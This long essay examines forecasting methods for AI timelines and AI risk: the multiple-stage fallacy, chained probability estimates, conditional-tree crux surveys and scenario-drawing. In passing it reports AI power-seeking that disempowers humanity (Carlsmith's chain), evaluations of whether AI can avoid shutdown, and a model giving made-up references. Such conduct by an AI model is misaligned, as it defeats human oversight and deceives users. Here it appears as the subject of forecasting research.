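Many readers had a more general objection, that the paper was an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post. Someone commits it by dividing an outcome into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a number that is much too small.

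Yudkowsky's example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, for an overall chance of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

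Yudkowsky thought people who reason this way make up to three mistakes. They don't properly condition each probability on the earlier stages, because it's hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if those stages happened. They forget that there may be several ways to reach the outcome. And they avoid numbers close to 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look improbable. To match the markets in 2016, a forecaster would have needed about 90% for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% for the other, which might have sounded overconfident.

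The example is weaker evidence against Silver's 2% than it looks. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* points out that a low advance probability may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. If 1.6% was right at the start and 74% was right after four stages, Trump's chance of passing those four must have been 0.016 / 0.74, or about 2%. Silver's figures made it 6%. He could have overestimated Trump's chances in the early stages and underestimated them in the late ones, with the errors cancelling out.

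Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that his numbers were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he argued that working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. He also wanted many more examples before anyone decided whether the method helps or hurts. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

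*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), posted the week after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their estimate, claims that multiplying stages systematically underestimates probabilities. Two disputed examples and a forecaster's memory aren't enough to settle whether it does. Checking the ten steps for each of Yudkowsky's three mistakes is more useful.

### Conditional probabilities that stay too low

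Each success in a chain is evidence about the conditions later steps will face. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would make the later steps more likely to succeed too.

This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose AI progress before 2043 will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and each of five steps has a 90% chance in a fast world and a 30% chance in a slow one. Each step then has a marginal probability of 60%, and multiplying the five marginal probabilities gives 8%. But the chance of all five steps happening is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 30%. The conditional probabilities rise from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because each success makes a fast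 world more likely. A forecaster who understood the principle but raised the last four probabilities only to 65% would get 11%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger. They gave a massive expansion of chips and power a 46% probability, and said their unconditional figure would have been much lower. They also adjusted their risk estimates for a world on the way to transformative AGI, expecting more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics but less from natural pandemics.

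Critics still thought the adjustment was too small in places. Much of the 30% for war came from the possibility that China invades Taiwan and cuts off the supply of advanced chips. But the estimate assumes step 5 has already happened, so the world would have expanded chip production massively, perhaps in many countries. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate may have relied too much on where companies make chips today. Another critic doubted that a depression would be as likely as in the past once AI was doing a large share of the world's work.

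The second step has a 40% chance that AGIs can learn faster than humans, given that the right algorithms exist. This seems low, because developers can run tens of thousands of copies at once and combine what they learn. Sanders replied that copies don't help much when each lesson depends on the results of the last one, as it often does outside simulations. That is an obstacle for some jobs, but the critic who brought up parallel learning needed it to be only ten times faster, which would reduce 20 years of experience to two.

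### Steps that AGI might do without

A chain of conditional steps is valid only if every step is necessary, and several of these can substitute for one another. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and more chips for inefficient algorithms. A very capable AI could do useful work with mediocre robots.

One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrically distributed, all five will be above average only one time in 32, but their sum will be above average half the time. Using conditional probabilities wouldn't fix this, because the method would still calculate the probability of the wrong event.

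Sanders answered that the paper allows for such trade-offs, since it considers a wide range of computing needs before settling on one number for inference and one for production. This is a good defence of steps 3 and 5. It works less well for the first two steps, where critics couldn't tell what it meant to have "the algorithms" before knowing how much computation was available. One critic thought the algorithms of 2023 would probably be enough if computation were almost unlimited.

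Some critics also wanted a different definition of transformative AGI. An AI that has no robots and is too expensive to replace most workers might still be able to take over a government or design a weapon. If the question is when AI becomes dangerous, cheap inference and good robots may be unnecessary. Removing those two steps raises the overall probability from 0.4% to about 4%, and also removing the expansion of chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders kept to the contest's definition. He argued that an AI that hires people to do its physical work hasn't automated that work, and that removing only the robot step would still give less than 1%.

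Both sides are right, but they are asking different questions. Someone planning for mass unemployment needs a forecast that includes robots, while someone worried about an AI takeover may not need to include them. Anyone who quotes the 0.4% should therefore say that it applies to AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply, including physical work.

### Routes left out

Five of the ten steps cover disruptions that could delay transformative AGI, but none covers disruptions that could bring it sooner. A war over Taiwan might destroy chip factories, but it might also start a government race to build AGI. One critic gave about a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

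Another critic proposed adding "rerailments", which would put the world back on course. The examples were an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. Suppose each has a 5% chance of rescuing a future that would otherwise miss the deadline. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Since 99% of futures are off course after step 5, nearly all of that 14% goes straight into the total:

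0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

Even if each rerailment were given a probability of 1%, the total would be about 3%, eight times the original estimate. Sanders agreed that adding such routes was very reasonable and would make the estimate much higher.

This correction can go too far. As *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains, people can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating each one. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. The critic's 5% figures were only illustrative, and they may be too high. If the first five steps are as hard as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed, transformative AGI would arrive decades after 2043 in most futures, and a boom or a race would have to bring it forward by decades to matter.

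### Which numbers make the difference

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own probabilities, and said readers would find it hard to get above 10%. In a chain this long, even probabilities that look optimistic give a low total. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Using 80% for every step when 90% would be correct is an error few people would notice in any single step, but it cuts the total by more than two thirds.

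The two halves of the chain are very different, though. The last five steps together have a 38% chance of going well. If these five figures were really marginal probabilities, the mistake critics suspected, the true chance of avoiding every derailment could be as high as 70%. That would require pandemics, depressions and the rest to derail progress only in futures where a war did too. Even this extreme correlation would barely change the result.

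| Change to the estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Derailments as strongly correlated as possible | 0.7% |
| No derailments at all | 1.1% |
| Cheap inference certain | 2.5% |
| First five steps at 80% each | 12% |
| First five steps certain | 38% |

A reader could therefore accept every argument about wars and pandemics and still think transformative AGI very unlikely by 2043. The reader would reach a substantially different answer only by disagreeing about algorithms, learning, costs, robots or production.

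Sanders thought the biggest disagreement behind those steps was over how much AI would speed up its own development. If it does so early, progress on all five steps is likely to accelerate together. He expected less of a speedup, because a company that automated half its research would soon be held back by the other half, and even researchers who cost nothing would need chips for their experiments.

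### Carlsmith's six steps

Forecasters have used the same method for the risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, from 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His six steps, each conditional on the ones before, were:

- People can build capable, strategically aware AI agents at a feasible cost (65%).
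- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It is much harder to make agents that don't seek power than to make ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the agents people use seek power in very damaging ways (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good (40%).
- The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

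The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics again complained of the multiple-stage fallacy, and one objected that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. A defender replied that this was false, because the 80% concerned incentives to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how to gain power.

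A chain of conditional steps can still produce a high probability. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals from well under 1% to more than 75%. Six steps at 95% each would give 74%, so a reader who assigns high probabilities to the steps can use his framework to argue for a very high risk.

Underestimating the probabilities of the steps would make advanced AI look further away in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' chain, which ends in an achievement, and safer in Carlsmith's, which ends in a disaster. Either error could leave someone who relied on both chains unprepared. The two errors would probably have the same cause, since both chains begin with whether people can build very capable AI in time.

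### What has changed since 2023

The clearest change is in the algorithms. In 2023, Sanders thought it obvious that nobody had the algorithms and data for AGI. Since then, AI systems have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and caught up with superforecasters, and the same general-purpose models can do both. Nobody yet has a system that can learn nearly every human task, but a 60% probability of having the algorithms by 2043 now looks too low.

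The 16% for cheap inference looks even worse. At $25 an hour, the $8 that Scott Alexander paid for an AI forecast would buy 19 minutes of one person's time. Forecasting is only one kind of task, and the hardest jobs may need far more computation. But a method that starts from 10²⁰ operations per second would have given little reason to expect expert forecasting at that price so soon.

Growth in chip production also supports the critics, as Amazon's orders have grown and investment in AI has surged. Whether this is enough for step 5 depends on how much computation an AGI will need, so anyone who lowers that estimate should raise the probabilities of both steps.

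Sanders chose self-driving cars as a test of learning in the physical world. He said in 2023 that robotaxis becoming common across the United States by 2030 but staying rare elsewhere wouldn't change his views, while cars that quickly learned to drive in new countries would be a strong reason to raise his forecast. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo had just paused its freeway rides after several cars entered a construction closure, the sort of unusual situation Sanders worried about, and progress so far is roughly what he expected.

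The case for raising the probability is weakest for robots. Proofs, forecasts and persuasion are all done on computers, so AI's performance on them says little about whether companies can mass-produce a machine that does a plumber's job. AI that is good at research might design better robots, but factories would still have to build them.

About three and a half of the 20 years have passed without a derailment, so the chance of avoiding all five for the rest of the period should be a little higher. If the risk is spread evenly, that chance is now about 45%, up from 38%. A war over Taiwan is still a danger because Nvidia still depends on suppliers there.

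A reader might now give the first five steps, for example, 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 80%. Together with 45% for avoiding derailments, these multiply to 8%, 20 times the original estimate. But the 45% also needs revising, because it assumes that transformative AGI would arrive close to the deadline. If it is on course for 2033, a war that delays it by five years no longer pushes it past 2043. Sanders himself said in 2023 that derailments would matter much less if transformative AGI turned out to be easy.

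## Choosing developments by how much they would change a forecast

Five of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten steps are about disruptions such as wars and pandemics, but removing all five would raise their forecast only from 0.4% to 1.1%. A forecaster could save a lot of work by asking at the start which developments would change the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute built a procedure around this idea between May 2022 and October 2023. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which developments in the coming decades would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. A question whose answer would change someone's mind in this way is a crux. A conditional tree is a diagram of cruxes that lead to a final outcome, and is a simple kind of Bayesian network.

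### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of extinction, then brainstormed events that could happen by 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. They picked the best event, or combined several, and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly strong warning signs. Those who expected advanced AI soon could choose earlier dates, and those who already thought extinction very likely could look for events that would lower their estimate instead.

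The researchers required interviewees to suggest events they thought were at least 10% likely. Without this minimum, the easiest answer is a catastrophe so extreme that it almost settles the question. The researchers also offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions. Even so, interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, and the researchers later wished they had asked for each event's probability during the interview.

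A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions, most of them with detailed resolution criteria. For example, one expert imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own lives, perhaps by blacklisting them, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question resolves positively if any of five things happens in a country by 2030. Two of these are AI systems keeping at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, and AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The other three concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

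The thresholds make the question easier to judge, but they also remove the condition that the response be inadequate, and a fairly mundane event might now be enough. McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. If each account had a different owner, that is more than 1% of the population. An AI fraud filter that kept as many accounts frozen for a year could count as a "warning shot" even if very few people saw it as a sign of danger.

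### How much an answer is worth

The researchers compared questions by their value of information, which depends on both how much the answer could change the forecast and how likely that change is.

The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and zero when the forecaster is certain. The value of information is the amount by which the forecaster expects the answer to reduce it. For a crux C and a final outcome U:

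VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) write the formula this way in *CruxBench*. McCaslin and colleagues describe it as the average distance between the old forecast and the new one, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The two versions give the same result if the forecasts are coherent.

Someone who is already 99% sure has little uncertainty left to remove, so all their questions would get low scores. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by the highest possible value, which is the entropy of the original forecast:

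percentage of maximum = VOI / H(P(U))

A score of 100% means the answer would settle whether the outcome happens, and 0% means it would not change the forecast at all. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and considers two invented events.

| | Shocking event | Ordinary event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.01% | 30% |
| Chance of extinction if it happens | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 0.995% | 0.57% |
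| Value of information | 0.0002 bits | 0.0028 bits |
| Percentage of maximum | 0.3% | 3.5% |

For the ordinary event, the calculation is 0.0808 − 0.30 × 0.1414 − 0.70 × 0.0508 = 0.0028. This is about 12 times the shocking event's score, even though the ordinary event would only double the risk and the shocking one would multiply it by 50. The shocking event scores lower because it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so the forecaster would almost always learn that it hadn't happened, which they already expected.

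An unlikely event can score well if it accounts for much of the risk. One superforecaster put the probability of AI locking people out at only 0.5%, but said that this would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so futures in which AI had locked people out made up half of the forecaster's 0.1% estimate. The question about this event scored 25% of the maximum.

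### What the superforecasters found informative

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for them and picked questions they thought the experts would find informative. The researchers used these quick judgments to choose most of the questions for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

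Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison favors the interview questions, most of which had passed a filter based partly on quick ratings by the same eight people. The researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity, and people often enjoy forecasting things that have little to do with extinction, such as whether a language model will beat a strong chess player. Two interview questions entered the survey through a random draw from the low-rated half, and they scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best platform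 questions. The interviews may well have helped, but some of the ninefold advantage probably comes from the filter. A better test would have filtered a few hundred platform questions in the same way.

Single answers also had a large effect. The question about AI locking people out averaged 3.55%, but one person scored it at 25% and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. Leaving out that rating reduces the advantage of the 2030 interview questions to between six and seven times, which is still large. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because one unusual person among eight might represent a real minority in a larger group. This is reasonable, but it makes the order of the questions very unreliable. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

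### Experts preferred other questions

Eleven experts also rated random selections of questions from the longer survey, so each question had only four to six expert ratings. The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
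| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high and safety looks poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
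| No AGI that appears aligned exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about visible harm. The experts learned more from questions about how capable AI becomes and whether it is aligned (does what its makers intend). If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of the risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. So even people who agree on a development's probability can change their forecasts in opposite directions if it happens.

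It isn't obvious whose ratings a planner should use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That gives no reason to prefer either group, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

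A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that a warning shot made the experts more worried, since it might also frighten governments into action. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that experts might not expect this kind of warning to produce a useful response. In another of its studies, mostly the same experts said that warning shots involving many deaths or a lot of damage would make them less worried, mostly because governments might be frightened into acting.

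Choosing developments by their value of information can miss some that matter for planning. If a forecaster thinks a warning shot would be bad news about AI and equally good news about governments, the two effects cancel out and the question scores zero, even though a planner would act very differently after one. The score only measures how much an answer would change one forecast, so it can't replace a list like Kokotajlo's, which includes developments that would change what people should do.

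### Links between the questions

The longer survey connects each question to extinction but not to the other questions. In the interviews, a 2050 event could depend on the 2030 event before it, but the raters judged each question separately, so their scores don't reflect this dependence. The scores also can't be added up, because if two developments nearly always happen together, learning about the second adds almost nothing once the first is known, even though both may have high scores.

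McCaslin and colleagues partly filled this gap with another survey. They took four of the superforecasters' top questions: AI locking people out, dangerous pathogens, deaths caused by AI, and an AI that seeks power. Seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, adding up to 100%, and estimated the chance of extinction in each case. A spreadsheet showed them the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied.

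Each person therefore gave a complete joint distribution for the four developments, without assuming independence or relying only on pairs. But the survey covered only six of the 2,775 pairs among the 75 questions. A joint distribution for all 13 interview questions in the longer survey would have required 8,192 combinations.

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both the pathogens and the deaths would happen, in which case the chance of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. If all four developments happened, the chance of extinction would be 10.7 times its original level, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times that level.

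Because these group figures are averages, they can show a correlation that no individual forecaster believes in. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two developments a 10% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and both consider the developments independent. Their probabilities for both happening are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But the average probability of each development is 30%, so if the two were independent, the probability of both would be only 9%. To find out whether superforecasters think two developments are linked, researchers need to look at each person's answers separately.

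One person can also dominate an average of small probabilities. The average chance of extinction rose from 0.25% in the earlier survey mainly because one superforecaster went from 1% to 4.2%, which by itself adds nearly 0.5 percentage points to an average across seven people. In the earlier survey, the deaths alone multiplied the risk by 23 on average, more than all four developments together did in the later one. This is possible partly because the researchers averaged each person's multiplier in the earlier survey, but in the later one they averaged the probabilities and then calculated a single multiplier.

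### The limits of the ratings

Forecasters have little practice with conditional probabilities about events decades away. Many of the superforecasters at first gave answers in which extinction together with a crux was more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The survey software detected these answers and prompted the forecasters to correct them, but it couldn't check whether coherent answers were good forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues point out that researchers don't know how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

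The quick ratings were a weak guide too. For the 2030 questions, the choices of the people standing in for the experts correlated strongly and negatively with the experts' own scores. A question about AI buying goods by itself, from the low-rated half, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. The 62 questions that never reached the longer survey may include better ones.

The full process would cost too much for most organisations. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each, possibly with help from language models.

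### Eight weeks of argument

The eight superforecasters who rated the questions had already spent weeks debating AI risk in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had recruited them, published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. A journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

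The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read, made forecasts, argued online and looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's change had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

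The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much either. The researchers calculated each crux's "value of discrimination", which is how much it would be expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. Of the cruxes that would bring the groups together, the best was about tests by ARC Evals (now METR) of whether AI systems can operate on their own and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, knowing the answer in 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

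Two people could therefore agree on nearly every development before 2030 and still disagree enormously about 2100. Resolving several cruxes together might narrow the gap more than resolving one, but the project didn't find a set that would close most of it. The groups disagreed more deeply about how quickly the world usually changes, and about whether a more intelligent species tends to wipe out less intelligent ones.

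The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. This suggests that a sceptic's 0.12% is partly a forecast that the worst effects won't come this century. But the question covers more kinds of harm as well as more time, so the similar answers don't show that the groups disagree only about dates.

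One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This is sensible, because people one trusts usually change their minds for a reason. But this crux is useless on a list of developments, because it leaves out what that reason would be.

### Comparing whole models

In both studies, everyone rated cruxes from a common list. Molly Hickman (2025) argues in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* that a common list can miss the real disagreement, because people divide up the world differently. Hickman worked on the conditional trees study and developed the paper's proposal with Rajashree Agrawal.

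Suppose Arjun thinks that a government's handling of two different crises depends on its general competence. Once he knows how it handled one, he can predict how it will handle the other, so he would learn little from a second question. Bernice thinks the two crises require separate abilities, so she needs both answers. They might assign the same probability to each outcome separately but very different probabilities to the combinations of outcomes.

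Hickman would have each person build their own tree, starting with a rough probability for the final outcome. They add a development that would change that probability, estimate the outcome's probability with and without the development, and recalculate the overall probability. In her example, this moves an estimate from 10% to 13%. They then ask what would change each new estimate, and repeat the process. Afterwards Arjun can put his probabilities into Bernice's tree, and she can do the same with his. This would show whether they disagree about how likely a development is, what it would lead to, or which developments belong in the tree.

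Hickman argues that the effort is worthwhile because experts know more than good forecasters but are worse at expressing what they know as probabilities. Farmers, for example, understand agriculture better than traders do but don't seem to be better at trading crop futures. If she is right, helping experts to state what they know could be more useful than finding better forecasters. The proposal seems best suited to small groups, since nobody can compare hundreds of trees that all use different questions.

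Hickman's version of the value of information accepts incoherent forecasts, on the grounds that a crux must be informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind. Suppose a person starts at 10%, thinks about a crux, and decides that the final outcome has a 13% chance whether or not the crux happens. Thinking about the crux was useful, but learning whether it happens wouldn't change their forecast. Yet Hickman's formula gives the crux 1.4% of the maximum, about as much as the superforecasters' pathogen question. The formula should start from the revised 13% instead, which gives the correct score of zero.

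Hickman also describes a small contest in 2023 in which people wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex in 2050. A version of GPT-3.5 that she and Agrawal had trained for the task also wrote some. Participants rated the cruxes without knowing who had written them, and on average preferred the model's.

### Testing whether minds change as predicted

The scores in the trees study are forecasters' predictions of their own future beliefs. In September 2026, Dai and colleagues, who include researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, reused the measure without relying on such predictions. They had eight language models each write one crux for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, choosing cruxes that would resolve within a given 30-day period. They then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before each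 crux resolved with the price in the 24 hours after.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per crux. Picking a random moment in the same period would have scored 0.007, and picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models tended to score higher, and newer models have since come out, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. Other news can move a price within the same two days, so the score of any single crux is unreliable.

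Small differences in a question's wording greatly changed how much its answer moved the market. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits.

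This approach needs an actively traded market and a question that resolves soon, so it can't show which developments should change a forecast of extinction in 2100. The institute has put some of its best questions on forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series includes questions on extinction, four of the cruxes, and the chance of extinction given each crux. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest surveying their participants again in 2030, when many of the questions resolve.

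They may not need to wait that long. The earliest of the 75 questions, on whether AI is writing review articles and commercial apps by itself, is due to resolve at the end of 2026, but it wasn't in the longer survey. A question that was in that survey may already have resolved. Its short summary describes a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that an AI behaved deceptively, but the full criteria are met if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its best systems was deceptive. In September 2024, a month after the trees study came out, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model sometimes gave references that its own reasoning showed to be made up.

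The superforecasters had given this question a 32% chance of a positive answer by 2030, and said that a positive answer would, on average, roughly triple their estimates of the risk. If the report from OpenAI counts as a positive answer, researchers could already ask them whether their estimates rose that much.

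## Writing a scenario one period at a time

The superforecasters in the conditional trees study had to predict how they would change their forecasts if certain events occurred years later. Kokotajlo's second way of using his button is more direct, because the user draws the next few years, treats them as history, and revises every credence before drawing any further.

Kokotajlo described the procedure in four steps:

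1. Fill each box with the chance that the development happens in the next five years, instead of before advanced AI.
2. Click the button and record the result as the history of those five years.
3. Change the credences to fit the following five years, given everything that has happened so far.
4. Click again, and repeat for as long as you like.

He used a random number generator to decide whether AGI arrived in each year. When he tried the method himself, he also wrote a short story about each period before moving on, to work out how its developments could fit together.

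Writing a scenario one period at a time lets events in one period change the probabilities in the next. Suppose a reader gives a large war a 10% chance in the first five years. If the draw includes a war, the reader gives a chip collapse a 40% chance in the second five years, and otherwise 10%. Applying the chain rule again, with whole periods as the steps, gives a war followed by a collapse a probability of 4%. The collapse has a 13% chance overall, so drawing the two periods independently would produce the same sequence only 1.3% of the time.

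Within each period, the button still draws every entry independently. Kokotajlo wrote that the method "mostly avoids" the problem of correlations, but whether it does depends on how quickly one development leads to another. Suppose a war is equally likely to begin in any year of a five-year period and would cause a chip collapse exactly one year later. The collapse would fall in the next period only if the war began in the fifth year. In the other four cases, the reader would revise the credences too late. Helmer's five-year scenes have the same weakness.

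One-year periods would fix this example, but covering ten years would then require 470 credences instead of 94. It's probably better to keep the long periods and make a single draw for each of the few most closely linked pairs.

The method is also slow. A reader can click the ordinary button thousands of times and count how often something happens, but nobody will revise 47 credences by hand that many times. In practice, the reader ends up with a story or two and can't tell how typical they are.

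### A trajectory that reached AGI in 2029

Kokotajlo's first draw, for 2020 to 2025, contained six developments. It's now possible to compare the story he wrote about them with what happened.

| Development drawn | Kokotajlo's story | The world by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Much better computing hardware | New designs make computation for AI far cheaper | Chips improved a lot, but they were expensive and scarce |
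| Prediction tools | AI prediction markets start to transform politics, war and project management | AI forecasters were still well behind professionals |
| Advantage to counterespionage | AI easily spots intruders on computer networks | Chinese hackers got into several large American phone companies |
| Credible commitment mechanisms | Companies make deals with self-enforcing blockchain contracts | Cryptocurrency boomed and crashed, but such deals stayed rare |
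| Worse collective epistemology | Traditional news media go bankrupt or turn to propaganda and clickbait | Social media became a major source of news, but many traditional outlets survived |
| Automation of labour | Ten million Americans lose driving jobs | Robotaxis operated in a few cities |

The story is a random draw and isn't meant as a prediction, though it would be a poor one. In it, Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021, and the law allows its robotaxis by 2023. If Kokotajlo had given each of the six developments a 20% chance, he would have expected most of them not to happen, and drawing all six would not show whether 20% was right. A fair test would score his five-year credences for all 47 entries, including developments that happened but weren't drawn, such as language tools, a surge of investment in AI and a large war in Ukraine.

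After the first period, Kokotajlo rolled dice to decide when AGI would arrive in the scenario, and got 2029. He then revised his credences and drew nine developments for 2025 to 2030. Better hardware, prediction tools and counterespionage came up again. The new ones were tools that automate science, interpretability tools, consolidation in chip manufacturing, a shift in public attention, a change in investment, and new social movements concerning AI.

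Kokotajlo's story connects nearly all of these developments. Job losses create a strong movement to ban or restrict AI. A study finds that Teslas are slightly more likely to run over Black or Hispanic people, so politicians demand to know why, and interpretability research gets much more support. Heavy investment drives up fixed costs until three companies in two locations make most of the hardware. Because few companies are left in the race and good counterespionage stops them from learning each other's secrets, one reaches superhuman AGI four months before its rival. He stopped the story in 2030, unsure who would win the struggle for control that followed.

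These connections make the method appealing, but they can mislead. The button drew the nine entries independently, and Kokotajlo supplied the causes afterwards. A good writer can connect almost any combination, so a coherent story isn't evidence that its developments tend to occur together. For the first period, the button drew only "automation of human labor". Kokotajlo invented the ten million lost jobs, which then became a fact that shaped politics in the second period.

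When he revised his credences, he also knew that AGI was coming in 2029. This is valid in principle, because a forecaster can draw the date first and then the developments, as long as the credences for the developments are conditional on the date. But the button was supposed to remove the temptation to invent a past that leads to a known ending, and knowing the date brings that temptation back. The story presents AGI in 2029 as the obvious result of conditions that he drew with a button and dice.

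The second period is now nearly two years old and looks more realistic than the first did. Investment has surged and public attention has risen, but neither was hard to predict once a dice roll had set the AGI date at 2029.

### From random draws to best guesses

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021) also uses separate periods, but not the button. Kokotajlo wrote about one year at a time, each time choosing what seemed to him a plausible continuation of the story so far.

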